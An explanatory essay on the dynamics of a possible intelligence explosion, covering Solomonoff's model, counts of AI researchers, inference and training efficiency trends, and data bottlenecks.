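In 1996, Yudkowsky described a four-year series in which each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before. Hutter calls this series "Solomonoff's law", and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also credits it to Ray Solomonoff's 1985 essay. That essay contains a different version, in which the number of researchers increases rather than their speed.

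Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, starts from a doubling every four years in the computing power that a dollar buys. He assumes that the rate of improvement is proportional to the size of the research community, counting both humans and machines. If machines double the size of the community, the doubling time falls to two years. Let *c* be the size of the community, *x* the computing power per dollar and *R* the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Then

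d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

Both *c* and *x* start at 1, and *A* is about 0.17, which gives the original four-year doubling time when *c* is 1. As *x* rises, the same spending adds more researchers each year, who make *x* rise faster. If a year's spending could initially buy the equivalent of the entire human community, *c* becomes infinite after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes about 21, which is less than five times as long.

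Solomonoff didn't expect an infinite number of researchers. He wrote that such infinities usually mean the equations have stopped being valid. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Costs had fallen that way only because engineers moved to radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors and then to integrated circuits.

The four-year series relies on four assumptions of its own:

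- Each doubling takes the same amount of thinking as the one before.
- Nothing except thinking takes any time.
- The designers move to the faster chips as soon as they have designed them.
- A chip that is twice as fast makes each designer think twice as fast.

The last of these doesn't fit Erdil's finding that a new generation of chips makes a copy only about 25% faster at a fixed cost. But a smaller gain only delays the result. If each generation takes two years of thinking at the original speed and makes the designers 25% faster, successive generations take 2 years, 1.6 years, 1.28 years and so on. These times still add up to a finite total, ten years instead of four.

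*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes later work by Hans Moravec, who found that the total time stays finite even if speed grows quadratically rather than exponentially. If successive generations think 1, 4, 9 and 16 times as fast, and so on, the times add up to about 3.3 years. With linear growth (1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), the total grows without limit.

The series is much more sensitive to the assumption that only the designers' thinking takes time. If making each generation of chips took just three months, forty generations would take at least ten years, however quickly the designers thought.

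### Faster relative to what?

Hutter explains why the parts that don't speed up matter so much. He imagines a society of software minds living in a simulated world. If more computing power speeds up the minds and their world equally, the only change they notice is that the universe outside appears to slow down. People outside see them getting more done, but the minds have no more time to think between events in their world.

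If only the minds speed up, they can think longer about each observation, and their decisions should improve. But from their point of view, information arrives more slowly, and Hutter suspects that there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information. If only the environment speeds up, the minds receive more information for each decision but have less time to consider it.

Like Hutter's faster minds, an AI researcher that becomes ten times as fast can do as much thinking during a one-day experiment as it used to do in ten days. It could use that time to plan the next experiment more carefully or work on another problem.

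Hutter also distinguishes speed from intelligence. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, not just faster, so a dog that thought a thousand times as fast still wouldn't be a scientist. The distinction is less clear for software, because many algorithms find better answers with more computing power. A faster AI researcher could check more possibilities before a deadline, but this would help only if it had a way to recognise a good one.

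Sandberg describes how the physical world limits fast computers. The more often a sensor takes readings, the less light or sound it collects for each one, and eventually random noise drowns out the signal. Large machines also respond slowly to commands, however quickly a computer sends them. Faster thinking should therefore help most with mathematics and small programs, where a computer can test an idea almost as soon as the researcher has it.

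## How cheaper inference multiplies the number of AI researchers

A company that can't make its AI researchers think faster may still be able to run more of them. Suppose an AI needs 10^18 arithmetic operations to do what a human researcher does in a day, and the company's chips can perform 10^25 operations a day. The chips can then do the work of ten million human researchers. If engineers halve the number of operations needed, the same chips can do the work of twenty million.

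*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* expresses this as a simple product:

*L* = *C* × *A*

Here *L* is the amount of AI labour, *C* is the inference compute the company devotes to research, and *A* is inference efficiency, the amount of research work done per unit of compute. Halving the compute needed for each unit of work doubles *A*, and therefore doubles *L*.

Efficiency can rise because each token takes less chip time or because a model needs fewer tokens to finish a job. Engineers can reduce the chip time per token by storing the weights in fewer bits. Chip time can also fall when chips spend less time waiting for memory, even if the number of operations stays the same, so it is safer to think of *C* as chip time than as a count of operations.

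Growth in the two factors multiplies. According to the research organisation Epoch AI (2026), the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If a company's compute grew at that rate while its efficiency tripled, its AI labour would grow 7.5-fold in a year. On the software route, *C* stays fixed, so all the growth has to come from *A*. AI researchers can work on improving *A*, and any improvement enlarges their own workforce. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the runaway version of this a "labour explosion", because the researchers become more numerous without becoming more intelligent.

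### A population without childhoods

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares efficiency gains to population growth. A child born this year won't join a laboratory for more than twenty years, and some researchers must spend time teaching until then. When an AI company doubles its inference efficiency, the additional copies it can run need no schooling and can start work once engineers install the new software.

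Cheaper inference can multiply the number of AI researchers only because they are software. Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up* that even if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, factory workers would still have to build each one from physical components.

The company also doesn't need to buy new chips to run its first generation of AI researchers, because a single copy of a model needs only a small share of the chips that trained it. *Counting AGIs* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expects that the same chips could run millions of copies once training is over.

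### Counting the workforce

*L* is uncertain for a real company, but Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (2025) gives a rough estimate. It divides the number of tokens OpenAI's chips can produce in a day by the number that corresponds to one person's working day.

Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that OpenAI's total compute was equivalent to 1.1 million H100 chips, and assumed that 44% of it, or about 480,000 chips, went to inference. At peak speed, these chips would perform roughly 8 × 10^25 operations a day. Epoch AI assumed that they reach only 5% to 30% of that peak, which gives about 10^25. It guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, uses between 50 billion and 300 billion weights for each token. At two operations per weight, the chips could produce roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

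Usage figures lead to a similar estimate. ChatGPT probably sent about 4 billion messages a day. At an assumed 4,000 tokens each, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day, and Epoch AI added a quarter for customers who use the models through their own software. It combined the two methods to get a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day.

It is harder to estimate how many tokens match a day of human work. One approach uses an estimate that people think at about 380 words a minute, or around 240,000 tokens over eight hours. This treats a token from GPT-5 as equal to a token of human thought. Another approach uses software tasks that METR has timed people doing. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, which would be 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day.

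Chan, Winter and colleagues made a similar calculation in 2026. They assumed OpenAI could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. They based the number of tokens in a working day on a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours.

| How the estimate sets a day's work | Tokens produced per day | Tokens per worker per day | Number of workers |
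|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 19 trillion | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Timed software tasks | 19 trillion | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 million to 24 million |
| Runs on AI research tasks | 10 trillion | 500,000 | 20 million |

Epoch AI's overall median is 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten in either direction, so their range runs from 2 million to 200 million. An older method divides a company's compute by an estimate of the human brain's. With Epoch AI's inputs, it gives only about 100,000 workers.

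These figures measure work, and the number of copies running at any moment could be quite different. At 28 tokens a second, a copy produces 2.4 million tokens a day, so it would take about 8 million copies to produce 19 trillion tokens in a day. Fewer, faster copies could do the same work if the chips' total output stayed the same.

Epoch AI's count also covers only tasks that AI systems can already do, so it does not mean that OpenAI could have replaced 7 million employees in 2025. Chan and colleagues go further and claim that once AI systems reach expert level in AI research, one developer's current compute could sustain the equivalent of "at least millions of top human researchers". Their token count measures how much the models wrote in a run, regardless of quality, so it does not show that the work would match a top researcher's. The claim depends on their stated assumption that an expert-level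 system would cost about as much to run as today's systems.

Even if that assumption is badly wrong, AI researchers could still greatly outnumber the thousands of human researchers at the leading companies. If an expert-level AI researcher needed a hundred times as much compute for each day's work, the central estimate would fall from 20 million to 200,000. The low end of the range would fall to 20,000, however, where the choice of assumptions matters a good deal.

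A company also can't give all its inference chips to research without abandoning its customers. In May 2026, an analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, found that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than supply. If research received a tenth of the chips, the company could run a tenth as many AI researchers as it could with all of them.

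Later chips could run many more copies. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory that manufacturers ship through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once across all companies, using the most advanced models. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, predicted that by the end of 2027 a single company could use 6% of its compute to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed. If speed and number were interchangeable, that would equal 50 million researchers at human speed.

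### How long a hundredfold increase takes

The growth of this workforce matters as much as its size. Chan and colleagues argue that if AI research were fully automated, efficiency improvements at the current pace would expand the workforce a hundredfold within months or years. They write that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. That is about 7% a year, or a doubling every ten and a half years.

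Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a hundredfold drop in price takes between about eight months and two years. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall, and more recent studies have found slower rates.

A hundred times as many researchers wouldn't make research a hundred times as fast, because they would repeat some of each other's work. Growth models represent this with a duplication parameter. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell argues that progress may depend on how well anyone can divide research among millions of virtual researchers and combine their results.

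### How fast a fixed ability becomes cheaper

Nobody outside the companies can observe *A* directly, so researchers use prices. In September 2026 Emberson and David Roodman estimated in *The plunging price of thought*, another Epoch AI report, that the cost of reaching a given level of performance had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. They found the cheapest model that could reach each level of performance on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games.

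They also counted the tokens each model used, so a low price per token gave a model no advantage if it needed far more tokens. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the report, gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science questions. OpenAI's o3, an early 2025 model, answered about 81% correctly at a cost of $0.30 per question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 per question.

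Prices fell fastest just after a model first reached a given level of performance, by an average of 66% a quarter, and the decline slowed to 32% a quarter two years later. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing the idea, that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early decline comes from shrinking profit margins. They also warn that companies may train models specifically to do well on benchmarks.

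Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a somewhat slower decline, of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, between April 2024 and November 2025. They too counted all the tokens a model used on a benchmark. They based their estimates on the models with the best price for their performance on science questions, mathematics problems and software bugs. The data on software bugs were too sparse to rule out the possibility of no decline.

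Gundlach and colleagues then tried to separate better algorithms from the other reasons for falling prices. They used models whose weights are public, because anyone can run them and competition should keep their prices close to the cost of the chips. Dividing the yearly price decline for these models by the yearly decline in hardware prices, about 1.4-fold, left an algorithmic improvement of roughly threefold a year.

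This is the most useful of these figures for estimating *A*. Cheaper hardware lets a company buy more compute, so it belongs in *C*, and lower profit margins don't let the chips do more work. But the threefold figure depends heavily on which models the researchers include. For science questions, the same calculation shows no improvement when it includes every public model rather than just those with the best value. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that many developers were aiming for other things, such as faster responses or abilities the benchmark didn't test.

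Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measured the posted price per token across the whole market for models of equal ability. It fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from roughly 10% to 59%. Nearly all the models kept their original prices, and the decline came from new models that offered more ability for about the same price. The price did not decline in the first seven months of 2026.

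The price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a task takes. An August 2026 version of Zhu's paper also reported a result for the price of a completed task, but the November version dropped it because the data couldn't show whether that price had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest at each level. Zhu's results therefore can't confirm or refute the 13-fold decline.

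If the chips stayed the same and *A* grew at one of these rates, the workforce would take between two and nine years to grow a hundredfold.

| Measure | Annual improvement | Time to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| Market price per token at equal ability | 1.7-fold | 9 years |
| Algorithms alone, best-value public models | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Lowest price for a fixed score, 2024–2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold | 2 to 2.9 years |
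| Lowest cost for fixed performance since 2023 | 13-fold | 1.8 years |

Nine years is still far shorter than seventy, but the gap between two years and nine is large enough to affect whether the feedback accelerates progress. Tadepalli finds that the rate of efficiency improvement is the largest source of uncertainty in his model.

### The newest models cost more to run

While a fixed level of ability became cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best-performing model on their three benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. Part of the reason, according to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, is that developers can get higher scores by using more tokens. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better result takes a hundred times as much inference, the best result costs ten times as much as before.

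A company with a fixed number of chips therefore has to choose between more researchers and better ones. Suppose it can run a million copies of its best model this year. If *A* triples, it can run three million equally able researchers next year. But if next year's best model needs five times as much compute for each job as this year's does now, the company could run only 200,000 copies of it. *L* = *C* × *A* describes the first choice well, but the company can't use it to work out whether 200,000 better researchers would achieve more than three million of the old kind.

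### Freshmen and Alec Radford

Tadepalli argues that standard growth models handle this choice badly because they add all researchers together in common units. If researchers simply add up, some number of first-year computer science students must be able to do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and the same reasoning applies to copies of a mediocre AI.

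He replaces the single total with a set of tasks, all of which research needs. AI systems can do some share of them, α, and people have to do the rest. More efficient inference increases the amount of work on the tasks AI can do, but it can't add any tasks to that share. With unlimited copies, the greatest possible research capacity is

human capacity × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61. If AI systems can do half the tasks, an infinite number of copies then raises research capacity about sixfold, because people can concentrate on the other half. At 90% of the tasks the limit is about 370-fold. If extra work on one task couldn't make up for another at all, the limits would be only twofold and tenfold.

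But a more capable AI also adds little research capacity if the company can run only a few copies. Even an AI that could do every task would only double capacity if the company had just enough compute to match its human staff. An explosion with fixed chips and a fixed staff therefore requires both the AI's ability and the number of copies to increase quickly.

This is a strong objection to counting today's AI systems as millions of researchers, but a weaker one to the claim by Chan and colleagues, which is about systems that have already reached expert level. A million copies of Radford would be very different from a million freshmen. No one expects companies to improve only efficiency, either. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes the labour explosion as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent whenever that was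 a better use of their time.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

If Radford had a blind spot, a million copies of him would all share it, so asking more of them to check a result wouldn't help much.

Averaging the judgments of many copies helps less when their errors are correlated. If *N* people each make an estimate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging the estimates is as accurate as averaging *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, averaging a million copies' judgments of whether an idea will work in a large model is no more accurate than averaging those of ten independent judges. The correlation between copies of the same model could well be higher.

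Shared errors are less of a problem when copies of a model do separate jobs, such as fixing unrelated bugs, but a shared misunderstanding of statistics could still spoil every experiment they run. Human researchers share errors too, because they read the same papers and follow the same trends. A company can reduce the correlation between errors by using models with different training, or by testing the work with a program instead of asking another copy to review it.

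Copies can also produce different answers, because the software picks each token partly at random. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a thousand independent attempts will almost certainly include a solution, so running more copies can make up for limited ability if a reliable test can identify the solution. If the chance is one in a billion, a thousand attempts are nearly useless. Even if a hundredfold gain in efficiency allowed 100,000 attempts, the chance of success would be only about one in ten thousand. A better-trained model might solve the problem on its first attempt.

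## How better training methods make a more capable researcher

A company can train a better model by using more compute or, on the software route, by finding a method that gets more out of the compute it has. If a new method reaches the same performance with half the training compute, training efficiency has doubled.

### Two ways to spend a gain

Researchers combine training efficiency and compute in a single quantity:

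effective compute = training efficiency × training compute

A company that makes training ten times as efficient can train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute and use the rest for experiments or for running more copies. Or it can use all the compute for training and get a model as good as the old method would have produced with ten times as much. The AI researcher becomes more capable only after the company has trained this better model.

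Better training methods can make a model much more capable. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models that took different tests on a common scale. Across past models, ten times as much training compute goes with about 15 more points. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. If more efficient training has the same effect as more compute, a tenfold gain in efficiency would add nearly as many points as separate those two models. The next 15 points would take another tenfold gain.

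### A new architecture, better data and a new training signal

Before the Transformer appeared in 2017, many language models were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads text in order and compresses what it has read into a fixed-size summary. A Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, can draw directly on all the earlier tokens when it processes each token. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of both. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to predict text with modest accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher standard.

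The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes how training text has improved. OpenWebText, from 2019, contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, datasets such as UltraFineWeb came from scrapes of the whole internet, filtered by a program that predicts which pages will improve a model. Gundlach and colleagues cite a study that claims a tenfold efficiency gain for one new dataset, although most older web datasets in the same study were within a factor of three of one another.

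Reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, came from a change in reinforcement learning. Developers had models attempt many problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded the successful attempts. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that this improved results by the same amount as using ten times more pretraining compute, though the longer answers take more compute to produce.

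Gains like these don't simply multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the Transformer and several later refinements separately, the product of the individual gains was 21.7-fold, but the same changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

### How fast training efficiency has improved

The usual estimate is that pretraining efficiency has improved about threefold a year. This figure comes from a 2024 study in which Anson Ho and colleagues compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Tadepalli reports that they estimated the pretraining compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months.

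Parker Whitfill and colleagues (2025) use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. They treat growth in the horizon as proportional to growth in effective compute. They put efficiency growth at about 3.5-fold a year, including gains from both pretraining and post-training.

Ho gave a much higher figure, tenfold a year, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026. This was his personal best guess for all of training, after reviewing published estimates that ranged from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. He also notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as the much older GPT-3 but did far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of twofold to fivefold a year.

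Gundlach and colleagues retrained old and new designs themselves instead of relying on published models, then extrapolated to larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as gains of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at large scale, though the second figure is 2.1 in the revised paper.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 (95%) |
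| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 1.5-fold | None |
| Gundlach and colleagues, large scale | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold to 2.5-fold | None |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | All training | 3.5-fold | 2 to 37 (95%) |
| Ho, 2026 | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80%) |

Estimates differ partly because the lower ones leave out post-training, which has improved quickly. They also depend on whether a company is catching up with existing models or building more capable ones. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 that matched an existing level of ability with less compute than any before them, and found gains of 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

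Catching up is easier partly because a new model can learn from the output of an older one, which engineers call distillation. Ho's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of a model called BERT while using 3% of its training compute. This was possible only because BERT had already been trained. An AI researcher trying to build a model better than itself has no such model to learn from, so catch-up rates are a poor guide to how quickly it could improve.

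The statistics are uncertain too. Ho writes that one of his models assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this assumption is wrong and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

### Gains that grow with compute

Ho himself finds a rate of tenfold a year hard to reconcile with how models have changed. At that rate, the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would have brought a gain of about a million-fold, yet the two models' designs are not that different. He thinks better data explains part of the gap. The rest may come from methods that save a larger share of compute in larger training runs.

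The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support this. They changed one component of a small Transformer at a time and found that most changes saved less than half the compute. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale between 2012 and 2023, whereas the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implied a 22,000-fold gain.

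They then trained both LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, reaching 352-fold when they extended the trend to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text, multiplied the gain by 3.7, and the other improvements they included multiplied it by only 2.6. The total gain was about 3,360-fold, which is much closer to the historical estimate.

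The mathematics behind this is fairly simple. Suppose the old method's prediction error falls in proportion to *C*^(−*a*) as compute *C* rises, and the new method's falls in proportion to *C*^(−*b*), with *b* larger than *a*. The factor by which the new method saves compute is then proportional to

*C*^(1 − *a*/*b*)

If *a*/*b* is 0.75, a 10,000-fold increase in compute makes the saving ten times as large. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, and at that rate that increase would take six and a half years. Efficiency would appear to rise by 42% a year even if nobody invented anything after the first year.

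The measured rate of efficiency improvement also depends on the baseline. In one of the paper's examples, the efficiency of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs. The same models are always twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate relative to that baseline is zero.

This is a problem for the claim that AI researchers could cause an intelligence explosion with fixed compute. Forecasts of what they could achieve often start from historical rates of efficiency improvement, but compute was growing throughout that history. Tadepalli calculates that the 2.6-fold gain that doesn't depend on scale amounts to only about 9% a year. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by the available compute.

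Such discoveries would still be useful if compute stayed fixed. Today's training runs are already enormous, so a team that found a successor to the Transformer could get its full benefit at that scale, missing only the further gains from growing compute. The team might have trouble recognising what it had found, because the new method could look unimpressive in a small trial. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate.

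Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected more compute each year. With a fixed amount, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Ho also observes that models improved in the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. Gundlach and colleagues got their largest figures by extrapolating to runs about 100,000 times the size of their LSTM experiments. Historical rates probably do overstate what AI researchers could achieve with fixed compute, but nobody can say by how much.

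### What ability adds to speed and number

Even if efficiency gains are smaller than they look, a modest gain in ability could matter a lot, because a more capable model can do tasks that extra copies of the old one might never complete. For example, Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people finish in hours or days.

A more capable researcher also chooses better experiments. If one in ten of its ideas works, it must test ten on average to find a good one. If better judgement raises the rate to one in five, it needs only five tests on average, and the same chips produce twice as many discoveries. A larger workforce with the old judgement would have more ideas waiting for the same chips. Better judgement also helps a researcher recognise that a project is failing before it has used up weeks of compute.

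AI systems seem to be getting better at making research decisions. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions made during AI research. Claude models from 2025 beat human researchers half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview beat them 64% of the time in April 2026. But choosing a sensible next step is easier than choosing a research programme, and Anthropic was assessing its own product.

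An experiment by METR illustrates how little extra effort can achieve without extra ability. METR gave AI agents increasing amounts of money to spend on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress largely stopped after a few thousand dollars. Spending on human labour kept producing improvements well beyond that amount, at a cost of around $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. The agents' results come from a single run, so another attempt might have got further.

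### From test scores to research skill

Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence on how much better a model gets at research when a new training method raises its score by, for example, 15 points. They call this the hardest part of the feedback to measure.

One approach is to ask how many extra copies of the old model would be as useful as the better one. Cunningham and colleagues calculate from a 2023 study that each point on the index is worth about 16% to 35% more copies. A tenfold gain in training efficiency would then be worth 9 to 90 times as many copies. Tadepalli's summary of the same study implies only about 3 to 10 times as many. Cunningham and colleagues caution that their figure combines results from different tasks and generations of models. The figure also holds only if enough copies can replace any amount of ability, which the NanoGPT experiment gives some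 reason to doubt.

Tests also leave out much of what makes research difficult. METR rates its tasks on sixteen kinds of messiness found in real work. The average task has about three of them, and none has more than eight. A program can score the answers, the goal is clear, and the model needs little outside context. Researchers often have to decide what the goal should be. Tadepalli's growth model calculates the share of research that AI can do from the AI's time horizon on these tasks, so it relies on task length being a good guide to whether an AI can do a task.

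Ho thinks people should be only slightly more sceptical of scores on popular tests because models are trained for them, since the models also improve at other things. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more direct method: randomly assign researchers more or less capable models and measure how much the researchers get done.

### Whether training data will run short

Ho thinks that most software progress comes from better data rather than better algorithms. Beren Millidge (2025) argues the same in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*. He objects that forecasters use "algorithmic progress" for everything that growing compute doesn't explain. If he is right, AI researchers will need a continuing supply of better data.

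Chan and colleagues give two reasons to expect a shortage of training data. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress past 2028. Models have also learned from examples of experts at work, but people may struggle to demonstrate skills no one has.

The shortage of text matters less for an explosion on fixed chips. Under Chinchilla scaling, the ideal amount of text grows with the square root of compute, so a training run with a hundred times the compute needs about ten times the text. If compute stays the same, so does the ideal amount. But the company would still need better text, and some improvements can't be repeated. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that filtering out bad web pages is one of them.

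Human work is an outside input, like new chips. Ho reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and that Surge AI, which supplies some of it, had more than $1 billion in revenue in August 2025. Part of past software progress therefore came from paying more people to produce training material. A company whose human workforce stopped growing would have to get AI systems to do more of this work.

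In mathematics and programming, models already learn from their own successful attempts, so the supply of examples depends mainly on compute. Chan and colleagues note that AI research suits this approach because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the result improves. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI systems could help design the environments in which models practice. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a lack of data would slow such an explosion but not stop it.

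The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel is less convinced that this kind of training leads to general ability. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a supply chain of companies that build environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argues that this approach is doomed if AI is close to learning as people do. His objection is stronger against AI that can do every job than against AI that only needs to be good at AI research. A better researcher might even invent a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

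The argument from synthetic data is weakest where answers have to come from experiments. In biology, Chan and colleagues expect progress to rely more on feedback that is slow, noisy or expensive. A model can propose a million drug molecules in an afternoon, but it can't learn which ones work in patients until someone tests them.

Some parts of AI research have the same problem. A model can practise speeding up a small program thousands of times a day. It has far fewer chances to learn which ideas will work in a full training run, because each result can take three months and a large share of a company's chips.

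## Which improvements reach a running model and which need a successor

AIs that do research could benefit from some of their discoveries within hours. Others would help only after their company had trained a new model, which can take months. The delay matters because an improvement can't help produce the next one until a working AI has it.

The table sorts software improvements by what they do to the existing model's weights.

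| Improvement | What happens to the existing weights | Delay before it helps | What it mainly raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving code, speculative decoding | Nothing | The time to install new software | Speed and number of copies |
| Quantisation | Software rounds them | Short, with little or no training | Speed and number of copies |
| Post-training | Further training adjusts them | Usually much shorter than pretraining | Ability |
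| Distillation | They stay the same while the model's output trains a smaller one | Shorter than training the original | Speed and number of copies |
| Pruning, conversion to a cheaper design | Developers remove or replace some and retrain the rest | A few hours for a small model, longer for a large one | Speed and number of copies |
| New pretraining method | Nothing, because a new model starts from scratch | Three months or more | Ability |

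### Improvements that take effect at once

Engineers can rewrite the serving code, the software that runs a finished model on the chips, without changing the model's weights. Speculative decoding also leaves the large model unchanged, but it needs a small model to guess ahead. Erdil calculates that it makes the existing Llama 3 70B about two-thirds faster. Quantisation changes the weights only by rounding them.

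Clean measurements of what serving improvements achieve in practice are hard to find. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) claims that GPT-5.6 Terra matches the earlier GPT-5.5 on intelligence tests at half the price, and credits improvements to both the company's models and its inference software. Terra is a different model from GPT-5.5, so the lower price doesn't show how much a company could save by running the same weights more efficiently.

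A company can also improve the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and a place to keep notes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord says an AI could improve itself in a loop that takes only seconds, by rewriting its own scaffold and then working inside the new version. But he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same, because the scaffold is only a tiny part of what makes an AI good at research.

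Serving improvements also yield little more speed once engineers have removed most of the avoidable waiting. A chip still has to read the weights it needs for each pass, and chips that share a model still have to exchange results.

### More training for the same model

Post-training can make an existing model more capable, and a company can do it again without repeating pretraining. Recent models got their step-by-step reasoning from this kind of training, and by one estimate that reasoning helps as much as using ten times more compute in pretraining.

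Chan and colleagues suggest repeated post-training as one way to avoid the long wait for a new model, but say it is unclear how far this can go. One limit is that reinforcement learning has almost nothing to reward if a model solves a problem only once in a billion tries. Developers can start with easier problems and work up, but this works only if the model learns something from them that it needs for the harder ones.

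Another limit is that someone or something has to judge the attempts. Ord notes that much recent progress has relied on answers a program can check, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. An AI might then keep getting faster at writing chip software while barely improving at choosing research projects.

### Fitting a new design to old weights

Developers can also turn a trained model into one that needs less compute to run. They can distill it into a smaller model, or prune it by removing the weights or layers that contribute least and then briefly training the rest to repair the damage. They can also replace part of the architecture and keep most of what the model has learned.

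The Chinese company DeepSeek changed how attention works in an existing model. Attention is the mechanism that lets a Transformer draw on all the earlier tokens in a text. It takes a lot of computation in long texts because each new token has to be compared with every earlier one. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how the company added a small component called an indexer to DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. The indexer gives each earlier token a rough relevance score, and the main attention mechanism then uses only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores.

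DeepSeek first froze all the weights outside the indexer and trained the indexer for 1,000 steps on 2.1 billion tokens. It then turned on token selection and trained all the weights so that the model could work while attending to fewer tokens. Finally, it repeated post-training.

In a text of *L* tokens, the number of comparisons ordinary attention makes grows with *L*². *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) explains that selecting *k* tokens for each new token reduces this to *L* × *k*. The indexer that selects them still has to score every earlier token, but each score takes much less calculation. At 128,000 tokens, the main attention mechanism uses about a sixtieth of the text for each new token.

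This could matter a lot to an AI researcher that keeps long notes. If the same conversion worked on Llama 3 70B, a B200 chip handling a 128,000-token text would read less than 1 GB of the 43 GB cache for each token, plus the indexer's own smaller records. The speed limit would rise from about 71 tokens a second to almost 114, and the AI would keep the same knowledge.

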